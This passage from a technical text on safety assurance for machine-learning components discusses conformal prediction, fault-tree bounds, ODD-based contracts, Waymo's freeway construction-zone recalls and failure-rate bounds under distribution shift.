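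The limit of this process would be a guarantee for each individual input. Zhou and colleagues report that if no single input has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements, no method can provide this guarantee for every possible distribution and still give informative answers. Any input x has a region around it so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain nothing from inside it. A second distribution could be identical except that every input in this region has a different true answer, y. The calibration data would look the same under both distributions, so the method would return the same set for x. For the guarantee to hold under the second distribution too, the set must contain y with a probability of at least 1 − α. Since y could be any answer, the set must contain every possible answer with at least that probability. With 40 classes and a permitted error of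 1%, the average set would contain at least 39.6 labels.

Digital images have a finite number of possible values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. In practice this makes no difference, because a car will hardly ever receive an exact copy of a calibration image. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) concludes that nobody can state the probability that a specific prediction set contains the true class. It is therefore a mistake for a planner to treat the set {stop sign, give-way sign} as 99% certain, because sets of this kind may be wrong far more or far less often than the average.

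### Prediction sets in a fault tree

An analyst can enter a coverage miss in a fault tree as a basic event if the downstream part of the system acts safely on every member of the set. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a robot that avoids every obstacle in the prediction set. For the road signs above, a car that stops is safe whether the sign is a stop sign or a give-way sign. The probability of a hazard from misread signs is then bounded by an OR gate:

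P(hazard) ≤ P(true answer not in set) + P(unsafe action although it is in the set)

The second term is small only if engineers design the planner to act on the whole set of labels. A planner that just picks the most probable label from each set fails as often as the original network, whatever the coverage. Sometimes no action is safe for every label in the set. If the set is {stop sign, motorway speed limit}, braking to a halt could cause the kind of accident the component is meant to prevent.

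*Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) describes a monitor that lets the system act only when the prediction set contains a single label. If the set contains several labels, the monitor raises an alarm so that a person can intervene. It flags an empty set separately, because this can occur when no label fits well and may mean that the input is of an unfamiliar kind. In tests on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and German traffic signs, the error rates always stayed within the chosen limits, and there were few alarms.

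The denominator matters when an analyst uses such a monitor. The permitted error limits wrong answers as a share of all demands. As a share of the answers that the system acts on, the limit is:

P(wrong, given a single label) ≤ α / P(single label)

If α is 1% and half of all demands raise an alarm, up to 2% of the accepted answers can be wrong. A fault tree can use the 1% if it covers all encounters with a sign, but needs the 2% if it covers only those in which the car drives itself past the sign without an alarm. The tree also needs a branch for the alarms, because a person who has to take over many times a day will sometimes do so badly.

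Alarms become more frequent as the permitted error shrinks. Seferis, Burton and Cheng examined this in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that conformal prediction on the best models of the time failed to deliver the guarantees needed for safety-critical uses. They also linked the sets to top-k accuracy, the share of images for which the true label is among the network's k most probable ones. If a set always takes labels in order of probability, sets of at most five labels can reach 99.99% coverage only if the network's top-5 accuracy is at least 99.99%. Calibration doesn't improve that accuracy, so if it is lower, some sets must contain more than five labels.

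In robot navigation, the cost takes the form of detours. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, simulated a robot whose laser sensor sometimes failed to see glass, whose view of many obstacles was blocked and whose estimate of its own position drifted. They compared three ways of planning a path. In one office layout, the results were:

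| Safety margin around obstacles | Successful trials | Average path |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the planner's own | 81.6% | 21.9 m |
| Fixed conformal margin | 89.2% | 24.8 m |
| Conformal margin that varies with the surroundings | 92.8% | 22.8 m |

A small network set the varying margin, having learned to leave more room in tight places and less in open ones. This margin was safer and more efficient than the fixed one, so the choice of score matters a great deal even though the coverage proof holds for any score. The best planner still failed in 7% of trials. A conformal margin limits only one source of error, and a trial can fail for other reasons.

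Class-conditional coverage has a further advantage at an AND gate. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds a failure detector to a controller that steers by camera, and calibrates it separately for each class. Suppose the controller would fail on one demand in 1,000, and the detector overlooks at most 1% of those failures. The analyst can then multiply:

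P(failure without a warning) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

If the 99% coverage were only an average over all demands, the bound would stay at 0.001. Failures make up 0.1% of demands, so a detector could miss all of them and still be right 99.9% of the time. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the detector's 1% miss rate is valid because the 1% is already a probability given that the controller fails. To establish that 1%, engineers need at least 99 recorded failures that resemble those in use, which are hard to collect from a good controller.

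### Limits on average loss

A coverage miss is all or nothing. For a detector looking at a street with ten pedestrians, engineers may care more about the share of pedestrians it misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to such losses. The engineers choose a setting λ that makes the prediction sets larger as it rises, and take the smallest λ for which:

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

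Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i, and B is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the unknown loss on the new example. If the examples are exchangeable and the loss never increases as the set grows, the expected loss on a new example is at most α. Ordinary coverage is the case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 999 examples and α = 0.01, the formula then allows nine misses, which again gives the 990th smallest score.

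An expected loss is generally different from a failure probability. A detector that misses an average of 1% of the pedestrians in an image may miss all of them in 1% of images, or one in ten of them in 10% of images. If a single missed pedestrian is enough for a collision, the detector fails on ten times as many images in the second case. An analyst who wants a figure for a fault tree should therefore set the loss to 1 when the event in the tree occurs and to 0 otherwise.

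The condition that the loss never increases as the sets grow also excludes some useful targets. A larger set of possible obstacles makes a missed pedestrian less likely but needless braking more likely. If engineers add the harm from both into one loss, it may fall at first and then rise as the sets grow, and the guarantee no longer applies. They can control missed pedestrians with this method, but they have to measure needless braking separately. Controlling rare events also still takes many examples. The formula has no solution unless n is at least B/α − 1, so limiting the average loss to 1 in 10,000 when the maximum loss is 1 again takes at least 9,999 examples.

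### Errors over several steps and components

A system usually relies on many prediction sets in a row, or on sets from several components. As at an OR gate, adding the permitted errors gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one set misses the truth, known as the union bound:

P(at least one miss) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_H

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, allows the label of a detected object to be wrong up to 1% of the time and the position of its box up to 10% of the time. By the union bound, the label, the box or both are wrong for at most 11% of objects.

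The union bound on error grows quickly when a component makes repeated predictions. Boursinos and Koutsoukos found that conformal prediction performs worse on sequences of inputs, since a single video frame may show only part of what the component needs. They therefore kept collecting sensor data until the prediction set contained a single label. This reduces alarms, but each additional frame is another chance for the set to contain only a wrong label. With a permitted error of 1% per frame, the bound reaches 10% after ten frames. Engineers can avoid this by treating the whole loop, from the first frame to the final answer, as one demand and calibrating that.

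Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, developed an indirect and a direct method to predict whether a moving system is about to break a safety rule, such as an aircraft having to stay above a certain height for the next minute. In both, a trained network predicts the path from the states so far, and a robustness measure shows how clearly a path keeps the rule, with positive values if it does. The indirect method builds a prediction region for the state at each future time and then takes the lowest robustness that these regions allow. The direct method calibrates a single number for each complete path, the difference between the predicted and actual robustness.

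The direct method needs much less data than an indirect method that uses the union bound. With the union bound, engineers who want to limit the total error to 1% over 100 time steps must limit it to 1 in 10,000 at each step, which takes at least 9,999 recorded paths. The direct method uses one score for each path and needs only 99 paths. But the indirect method's regions remain valid when the safety rule changes, so the engineers do not have to recalibrate.

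Suppose the direct method yields a threshold C, and the monitor reports "safe" whenever the predicted robustness is greater than C. In at most 1% of all runs, the monitor reports "safe" and the system then breaks the rule. This 1% is a share of all runs, not of the runs reported as safe. If the monitor reports "safe" in only a tenth of runs, up to 10% of those reports could be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues mention in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional. They tested both methods in numerical experiments with an F-16 fighter aircraft and a self-driving car.

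### Bounds on a failure probability

Some researchers want to use conformal prediction to put an upper bound on the failure probability itself. This is equivalent to a lower bound on reliability, the subject of *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024). Whether the conformal theorems justify such a bound is disputed.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses a network to estimate the states from which a system can remain safe. The paper samples starting states, follows the system from each one, and applies conformal prediction to the results to bound the share of unsafe runs. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that this reasoning is invalid because the conformal prediction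 theorem concerns how often prediction sets are correct, not how often the system fails.

The original example uses two calibration runs, but the point is clearer with 299. Each run scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the threshold is the highest score. If all 299 runs are safe, the prediction set for the next run is {safe}. If any run is unsafe, the set is {safe, unsafe}. Under the theorem, at least 95% of such tests produce a set with a coverage of 99% or more. If the system fails in 5% of runs, nearly every test includes an unsafe run and produces {safe, unsafe}. That set satisfies the theorem because it covers every outcome, but it gives no information about the 5% failure rate.

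Coppola and Mazo go a little too far in concluding that the method can't provide a valid confidence interval for the failure probability. If an engineer decides in advance to report "at most 1%" when all 299 runs are safe and no limit otherwise, the report will be wrong in at most 5% of tests. The limit is therefore valid, although the procedure is only the ordinary failure-free test in a more complicated form. Coppola and Mazo are right that the engineer must not choose the limit after seeing the results, as they say Lin and Bansal did, and that the standard binomial intervals are better suited to the task. After three unsafe runs in 299, for example, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact method, gives an upper limit of about 2.6%, whereas the prediction set gives none.

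Conformal prediction can contribute more when each run yields a measurement instead of a simple pass or fail. In structural engineering, a structure fails when a quantity g, such as its remaining strength, falls to zero or below. Simulations of g are slow, so engineers train a cheap statistical model to predict it. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) uses conformal prediction sets around such predictions to certify an estimate of the failure probability. The basic logic can be written in one line. If the interval around the prediction contains the true g with a probability of at least 1 − α, and its lower end is l, then:

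P(g ≤ 0) ≤ P(l ≤ 0) + α

A structure can fail only if the prediction interval reaches down to zero or misses the true value, so the failure probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of those two events. The fast model can estimate the first probability from millions of cases, but the second is bounded only by α, the interval's allowed miss rate. If the interval reaches zero in 3 cases out of 10,000 and α is 1%, the bound is 1.03%, nearly all of it from α. Lowering the bound to 4 in 10,000 requires an α of 1 in 10,000, and therefore at least 9,999 slow simulations for calibration. With that many simulations, engineers could also estimate the failure probability directly.

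In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) aim for a forecast that changes with the situation. Their system uses a vehicle's latest camera images to predict the chance that it will stay safe for a given number of further frames, for instance that a racing car will stay on the track. They want the forecasts to be calibrated, so that the vehicle stays safe in about 90% of the moments with a forecast of 90%. Such forecasts are more useful to a driver or a supervising program than one average for all conditions. Calibration is achievable because it applies to moments grouped by forecast and does not require a guarantee for each image.

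Mao and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, one network forecasts directly from the images. In the second, a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene develops, forecasts the coming images or a compressed form of them, and a separate evaluator judges whether they are safe. A conformal step then adjusts the raw scores so that they work as probabilities. Forecast images look less like real ones as errors build up, so Mao and colleagues also let the evaluator adapt to them without new labels.

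Tests of the designs used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical racing cars. The two-part design did better over long horizons, and the adapted evaluators remained highly accurate, with substantially fewer false positives, when the images changed. Far ahead, it was also easier to predict a calibrated chance of being safe than a plain "safe" or "unsafe".

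A vehicle can use such forecasts to determine when to slow down. Errors of a few percentage points may not matter for that purpose, but they matter a great deal in a fault tree. To check a forecast of 99.99%, engineers need tens of thousands of independent moments with that forecast, and they should expect only a handful of failures among them.

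## Operational design domains and failure rates that vary with context

Engineers can also divide the conditions of use into situations, such as rain at night, and give the component a separate failure probability for each. They usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system or component should work. A driverless taxi's ODD might include city streets and motorways, day and night, dry weather and rain, but not snow.

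### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

An ODD lists the allowed conditions, while an operational profile gives their frequencies. The two cars in the earlier day-and-night example could have the same ODD, since both are allowed to drive at any hour, yet the same detector misses 1.9% of objects in one and 5.5% in the other. If an engineer knows just the ODD, the only safe figure is the night rate of 10%.

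Changing the ODD changes the profile too. If the manufacturer removes night driving, all remaining encounters happen by day and the miss rate falls to 1%, provided the car stays off the road after dark.

A network needs its own ODD, separate from that of the system around it. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that car makers apply "ODD" to the whole system, while EASA calls the system's conditions the Operational Domain and keeps "ODD" for the AI/ML constituent, the part that contains the trained model. The constituent's ODD is more detailed, because developers use it to check whether their data are complete and representative. It gives the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, so in EASA's usage an ODD includes part of the operational profile.

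For Pai's sign detector, the aircraft's ODD might include taxiing at up to 30 knots in daylight. The network receives only images, so its ODD has to describe image properties such as the size of the sign in pixels, the brightness and the blur. A low sun could be within the aircraft's ODD and still produce images brighter than any the developers tested, which would put the network outside its own ODD.

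### A contract for each situation

Engineers can write situation-specific failure probabilities as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component does if certain conditions hold. The situation is the assumption, and the failure probability is the guarantee. For the detector, the contract would be that it misses at most 1% of objects by day and at most 10% at night.

The detector's supplier can write this contract without knowing where the car will drive. The car maker adds the frequencies and takes the weighted average, as before. It can also start from a limit on the miss rate and work out how many encounters can happen at night. If a share w of encounters happens at night, the miss rate is at most 0.01 + 0.09w, so a limit of 2% allows no more than 11% of encounters at night.

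Separate figures also help engineers plan tests. Suppose 1 airport sign in 1,000 stands in fog. A test of 15,000 approaches, the number needed for Pai's target of 2 missed signs in 10,000, would include only about 15 in fog, too few to give a usable figure for fog. If the engineers reserve a tenth of the target for fog, the component may miss 2% of the signs there, and 149 approaches in fog without a miss are enough to show at 95% confidence that it meets this limit. For the other signs, the component then has to meet a limit of 1.8 in 10,000, which takes about 16,600 approaches to show instead of 15,000.

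Each situation needs more testing as the number of situations grows, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that 20 limits all hold, engineers can test each one at 99.75% confidence. That takes about 6/p failure-free demands in each situation, twice the usual 3/p.

### A pedestrian detector in different weather

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for building such contracts from data and updating them during operation. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it. The method divides the ODD along dimensions such as weather and time of day, and each combination of values is a situation. Within each situation, the method treats demands as exchangeable and the failure probability as roughly constant.

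It records the evidence in subjective logic, a system of calculation that separates what the evidence supports from what remains unknown. An opinion about a claim, such as "the detector finds this person", divides a total of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated probability of success is b + a × u, where the base rate a is the probability assumed when there is no evidence. With a = 0.5, the estimate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). The uncertainty u depends only on the number of observations, not on whether they were independent or correctly labelled.

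Herd and colleagues first simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain in rare situations. The simulation kept each rate constant and always provided the true situation, so this result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

They then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes with labels for the weather and time of day. Each person in an image counted as one demand. The results for people included:

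| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.00008 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the pooled recall because it comes from only 22 of the 24,650 people. Removing fog at dawn and dusk from the ODD would raise the pooled recall only from 0.6532 to 0.6536, so an engineer who looked at the average alone would have no reason to exclude those conditions.

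If the 22 observations are independent, the true recall in that fog has a 95% probability of being between about 0.10 and 0.44. Herd and colleagues place this situation among those where recall appears adequate but the evidence is thin. The evidence is thin, but even 0.44 is far below the pooled figure, which already points to a serious weakness. A bigger doubt is whether the observations are independent, because the 22 people may appear in only a few images, and people in the same image share the same fog.

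These figures also count people in single images, so they can't go into a fault tree as failure probabilities per encounter.

### The 21-fold difference in uncertainty

Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurred. The estimated recall was again 0.653, as expected when the weights come from the same images. The uncertainty was 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value. They attribute the higher uncertainty to situations with little data and to incomplete knowledge of how often each situation occurs, and they argue that pooling can understate uncertainty.

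The factor of 21 makes the 95% interval for recall less than five times as wide, going from 0.647–0.659 with the pooled figure to 0.626–0.681 with the combined one.

Much of the difference comes from dividing the data. With n observations in k situations, the weighted average of the situations' uncertainties is about 2k/n, which is k times the pooled value. Twenty situations would therefore produce roughly a twentyfold difference even if the detector performed equally well in all of them. The pooled interval already accounts for chance variation in how often each situation appears, as long as the observations are independent draws from the profile in use.

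Herd and colleagues are right that the pooled figure can mislead, but a wider interval is a poor remedy. If half of a fleet's encounters are in clear daytime and half are on rainy nights, the expected recall is (0.650 + 0.581)/2, or about 0.616, which is below both intervals. The engineer can calculate this only from the separate rates, which are the method's most useful product.

The frequency of each situation needs to be estimated as carefully as the failure rate. CUBICS multiplies the beliefs about separate dimensions to get the probability of a combined situation, which treats the dimensions as independent. If 1% of encounters happen in fog and 5% at dawn or dusk, the product is 0.05%. But fog often forms at dawn. If half of the foggy encounters happen at dawn or dusk, the true share is 0.5%, and the product understates that situation's contribution to the risk by a factor of ten. Counting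 the combinations directly avoids this error but requires more data.

### Misjudging the situation

Evidence assigned to the wrong situation distorts the estimates. To test this, Herd and colleagues reassigned up to half of the clear-daytime evidence to snow at night, which had plenty of data, and to fog at dawn or dusk, which had little. Both situations then looked safer than they were, and the effect was much stronger in fog.

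Herd and colleagues' formulas double the estimated recall in fog, from 0.25 to 0.51, if only 1% of the clear-daytime observations (about 42) are wrongly classified as fog. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 because more observations are counted as fog. The error therefore makes the estimate wrong while reducing its stated uncertainty, although Herd and colleagues write that such errors increase the uncertainty and that the result is not falsely precise.

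During operation, a car may be unable to determine which situation it is in. CUBICS then splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the car assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. This splitting can permanently bias the estimated failure rates.

Take the detector that misses 1% of objects by day and 10% at night. Suppose a light sensor indicates either "80% day" or "80% night", equally often, and that these probabilities are accurate. Misses then occur on 2.8% of the demands marked "80% day" and 8.2% of those marked "80% night". With unlimited data, the method arrives at:

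estimated miss rate by day = 0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 0.082 ≈ 0.039

estimated miss rate at night = 0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 0.082 ≈ 0.071

The overall average is still correct at 5.5%, but the estimated night rate is too low by almost a third because the method does not account for misses as evidence about the situation. Under an "80% day" reading, the probability that it is night rises from 20% to 71% when the detector misses an object. A statistical model that estimated the rates and the situations together could use this evidence.

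The base rate matters most where data are scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimated recall in fog from 0.22 to 0.28 but had almost no effect in clear daytime. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. That is more sensible than zero, but an analyst who entered the corresponding miss probability of 0.67 in a fault tree would be using a number that depends mostly on the base rate.

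### Limits of dividing the ODD into cells

Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 cells. Adding four road types, three traffic densities and a clean or dirty lens makes 360. The 24,650 people in the BDD100K test would average 68 per cell, and the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk would be spread over 24 cells, about one in each. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic ODD could have dozens of dimensions, which would leave many guarantees dominated by the base rate. They suggest hierarchical or factored models, which pool evidence from related situations. Such models need less data, but engineers have to justify assuming that the situations are alike.

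A division can also omit the most important dimension. The detector missed 35% of people even in clear daytime, almost the same as overall, so bad weather and darkness cannot explain most of its misses. Distance and obstruction are more plausible causes. Herd and colleagues note that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more serious than missing a distant, partly hidden one, but their test counts both equally. A safety engineer would learn more from a contract that separated people by distance than from one that separated them by weather. The engineer could apply it to labelled test images, but the car could not use it to estimate its current risk, because it has no distance measurement for a person it has failed to detect.

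Failure rates can also vary within a cell. Suppose the detector's miss rate at night is 4% on lit roads and 16% on unlit ones, with equal numbers of encounters on each, so that the average is 10%. If the car starts driving only on unlit roads, its miss rate rises to 16%, although it is still in the "night" cell. The 10% guarantee was correct only for the original mix of roads. A contract with cells therefore still depends on an operational profile inside each cell, and engineers have to choose cells in which the mix of conditions has little effect on the failure rate.

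CUBICS also assumes that the cells cover every condition the component will meet. A condition that nobody listed has no cell, so it doesn't count toward the average failure rate.

Herd and colleagues tested contracts for only one component. They propose that a detector's guarantee could serve as evidence for the assumptions in a planner's contract, but leave combining several components to future work. Their results therefore support situation-specific figures for a basic event in a fault tree, but don't show how to combine them with figures for other parts.

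### Recognising the boundary of an ODD

An analyst who wants a fleet's average failure rate needs only the frequencies of the situations. A car that has to stop at the edge of its ODD must also recognise that edge while driving. The contract gives no guarantee beyond it, so the fault tree needs another branch:

P(failure outside ODD) = P(outside) × P(car continues, given outside) × P(failure, given that it continues outside)

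Suppose a car's component fails on 1 in 10,000 demands inside its ODD, and 1 demand in 1,000 falls outside it. If the car keeps driving in a tenth of those outside cases and the component then fails half the time, these failures add 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 in 10,000, which raises the total by half. If the car never detects that it has left the ODD, and so always keeps driving, they add 5 in 10,000, five times the figure inside the ODD.

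Some boundaries are easy to check because a car can compare its position with a map. Waymo, for example, shows its ODD for Northern California as a map of a deployment area, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded area on 21 November 2025. A row of cones that workers put out an hour ago is harder to check for, because the car usually has to recognise it with the same cameras and other sensors it uses to drive.

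NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator, describes 13 entries by Waymo cars into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These are different events in a fault tree, because better perception would not help a car that had recognised the closure but judged another hazard to be more important.

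Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated its software again to reduce exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered another closure.

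KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places that closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. After this incident and another car's apparent attempt to get around the highway patrol the same week, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped all its US freeway service, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

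These incidents alone don't give a failure probability for recognising closures, because that also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The entries were also not independent. The 13 in spring happened on only three days, and cars with the same software can be expected to make the same mistake at the same closure.

A car can also detect a dangerous condition but respond badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. The car also has to retain what it has detected. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a car had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

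People outside the car can supply some boundaries. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which cars already inside must leave. The car then doesn't need to recognise the boundary from images, but only for hazards that officials have reported.

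Manufacturers can also move the boundary to one that the car can identify reliably. According to NHTSA, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy for flooding. Rivers reports that it removed freeways from the service because of closed lanes while it worked on a lasting remedy. A car can locate freeways on a map, but the new boundary also excludes freeway trips on which all lanes are open.

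## When the conditions of use drift from the test data

Conditions can also change while a car stays inside its ODD. The sun is lower in winter, dirt builds up on a lens, and electric scooters appear on streets where the developers filmed only bicycles. Any such difference between the distributions of the test data and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift. The fourth premise, that an estimate holds in use, depends on how large the shift is and whether it makes the inputs on which the network fails more common.

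### Three kinds of shift

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between each input and its correct answer unchanged. For example, a car's camera records more wet roads in winter, but an image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. In the formula P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x), only Pr(x) changes.

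Under label shift, some classes become more common, but the images within each class look the same as before. When a car moves from the motorway to the city, more of its images contain a pedestrian. Pr(x) changes again, and engineers can calculate the new total error rate from the error rate for each class. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of the images that contain one and reports a pedestrian in 0.1% of the others. If the share of images with a pedestrian rises from 2% to 20%, the total error rate rises from 0.12% to 0.28%. The chance of missing a pedestrian stays at 1%, so a fault tree that uses that figure needs only a new demand rate.

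Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. If a road authority decides that scooter riders count as pedestrians, a network that labels them as vehicles starts to fail on images it used to classify correctly. The error indicator 1_f(x) changes, although the images and the network's weights may not have changed. Unlabelled images from the car can therefore reveal a covariate shift but not a concept shift.

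### How far the failure probability can move

Statisticians call the amount of probability that moves between two profiles the total variation distance, and it sets the limit already used for the two cars:

TV = ½ × Σ |Pr_new(x) − Pr_old(x)|

|P_new(failure) − P_old(failure)| ≤ TV

The sum is halved because it counts the probability that moves twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from inputs that the network handles to inputs on which it fails. For a concept shift, the analyst has to compare the joint distributions of inputs and their right answers.

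This bound rarely helps when the permitted failure probability is tiny. Suppose the sign detector misses 2 signs in 10,000 in tests, and 1% of the probability then moves. The bound allows 102 missed signs in 10,000, which is 51 times Pai's target. To guarantee no more than 3 in 10,000, engineers would have to know that at most 0.01% of the probability had moved. If a new kind of sign appeared once in 10,000 approaches on average, they would need to observe about 30,000 approaches, twice as many as the original test needed, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

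*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same limit for the loss of coverage and calls the distance impractical to estimate without the two probability densities, which nobody can write down for camera images. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound that compares the scores instead of the raw data, which can make the bound much tighter. If a new camera gives every image a slight tint, no new image equals an old one, and the distance between the old and new images is 1, its maximum. But if the tint barely affects the network's output, the scores hardly change. However, engineers need labelled images from the new camera to calculate the scores of the true labels, and with those images they could count the failures directly.

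For rare failures, it is better to limit the ratio of each input's new frequency to its old one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new, with no other change. No input becomes more than about 21 times as common, so the failure probability can grow at most 21-fold. For the sign detector, this gives an upper bound of 42 missed signs in 10,000, compared with 102 from the total variation bound. For a network that fails once in a million demands, the ratio bound is 21 in a million, while the total variation bound is still about 1%. But the ratio is infinite for anything that was absent from the old data, such as the scooters.

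### Repairs for a known or limited shift

Engineers can correct the calibration if they know how many times as common each input is in use as in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by this ratio, called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images show daytime and 100 show night, but half of the images in use will show night. Each day score gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night score gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. A new night image also has a weight of 5, which brings the total to 1,005. Because its true label is unknown, the method assigns it the highest possible score. With a permitted error of 1%, a weight of about 10 may lie above the threshold. The new image takes up half of that, which leaves room for only one night score or nine day scores. If the permitted error is below about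 0.5%, the prediction set for a night image must contain every label. Without the shift, 1,000 examples would support a permitted error of 0.1%.

Pournaderi shows that weighting effectively shrinks the calibration set. With a permitted error of 5%, the set in the subgroup example shrinks to about a fifth of its original size. The reduction is less than 21-fold because the subgroup's share of the new population is smaller than the permitted error. This advantage disappears when the permitted error is 2 in 10,000. Engineers who relied on the 21-fold limit would then have to show a miss rate of about 1 in 105,000 under the old conditions, which takes about 314,000 approaches without a miss. Running 15,000 approaches under the new conditions would be cheaper.

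The ratios also have to be accurate. Pournaderi cites a result showing that coverage falls by at most half the average error in the weights. An average error of 0.01 could therefore lower coverage by half a percentage point, which is 25 times Pai's target.

Even correct ratios are not enough if the relation between images and answers changes. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study classes that stay as common as before but change in appearance. For example, a certain blurred shape may nearly always be a 3 when the camera is clean, but an 8 half the time when the camera is noisy. Reweighting the clean-camera images would still treat that shape as nearly always a 3.

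Robust methods replace knowledge of the shift with a limit on it. Siahkali and colleagues assume that the shift moves each image by at most a distance ρ and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If C is the highest density of the scores, then:

loss of coverage ≤ C × L × ρ

If the shift can change a score by 0.02 and the density is at most 3, coverage falls by at most 6 percentage points. To keep the loss below 1 in 10,000, the change in score could be only about 0.00003. Engineers have to know ρ in advance, for instance from a physical limit on a sensor's noise. No such limit applies to inputs that an attacker or an optimiser picks because the network fails on them.

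In *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) instead limit the error in the weights by taking a lower and an upper bound for each one. They report a band wide enough to cover every combination of weights within those bounds. The bands widen under stronger shifts and narrow as the sample grows.

### Feedback and fresh labels

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift, but it needs to know after each demand whether the last prediction set contained the true answer. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) updates the error setting as follows:

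next setting = current setting + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target share of misses, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the last set did not contain the true answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the setting, which makes the next set larger. For any sequence of data, the share of misses approaches α in the long run. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) extends this result to a version of the method that adapts faster.

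In the proof, adding up the updates shows that the setting has changed by γ × (αT − number of misses) after T demands. If the first setting lies between 0 and 1, every later setting stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the average miss rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005, guaranteeing an average miss rate within 0.0001 of α takes about 2 million demands with known answers.

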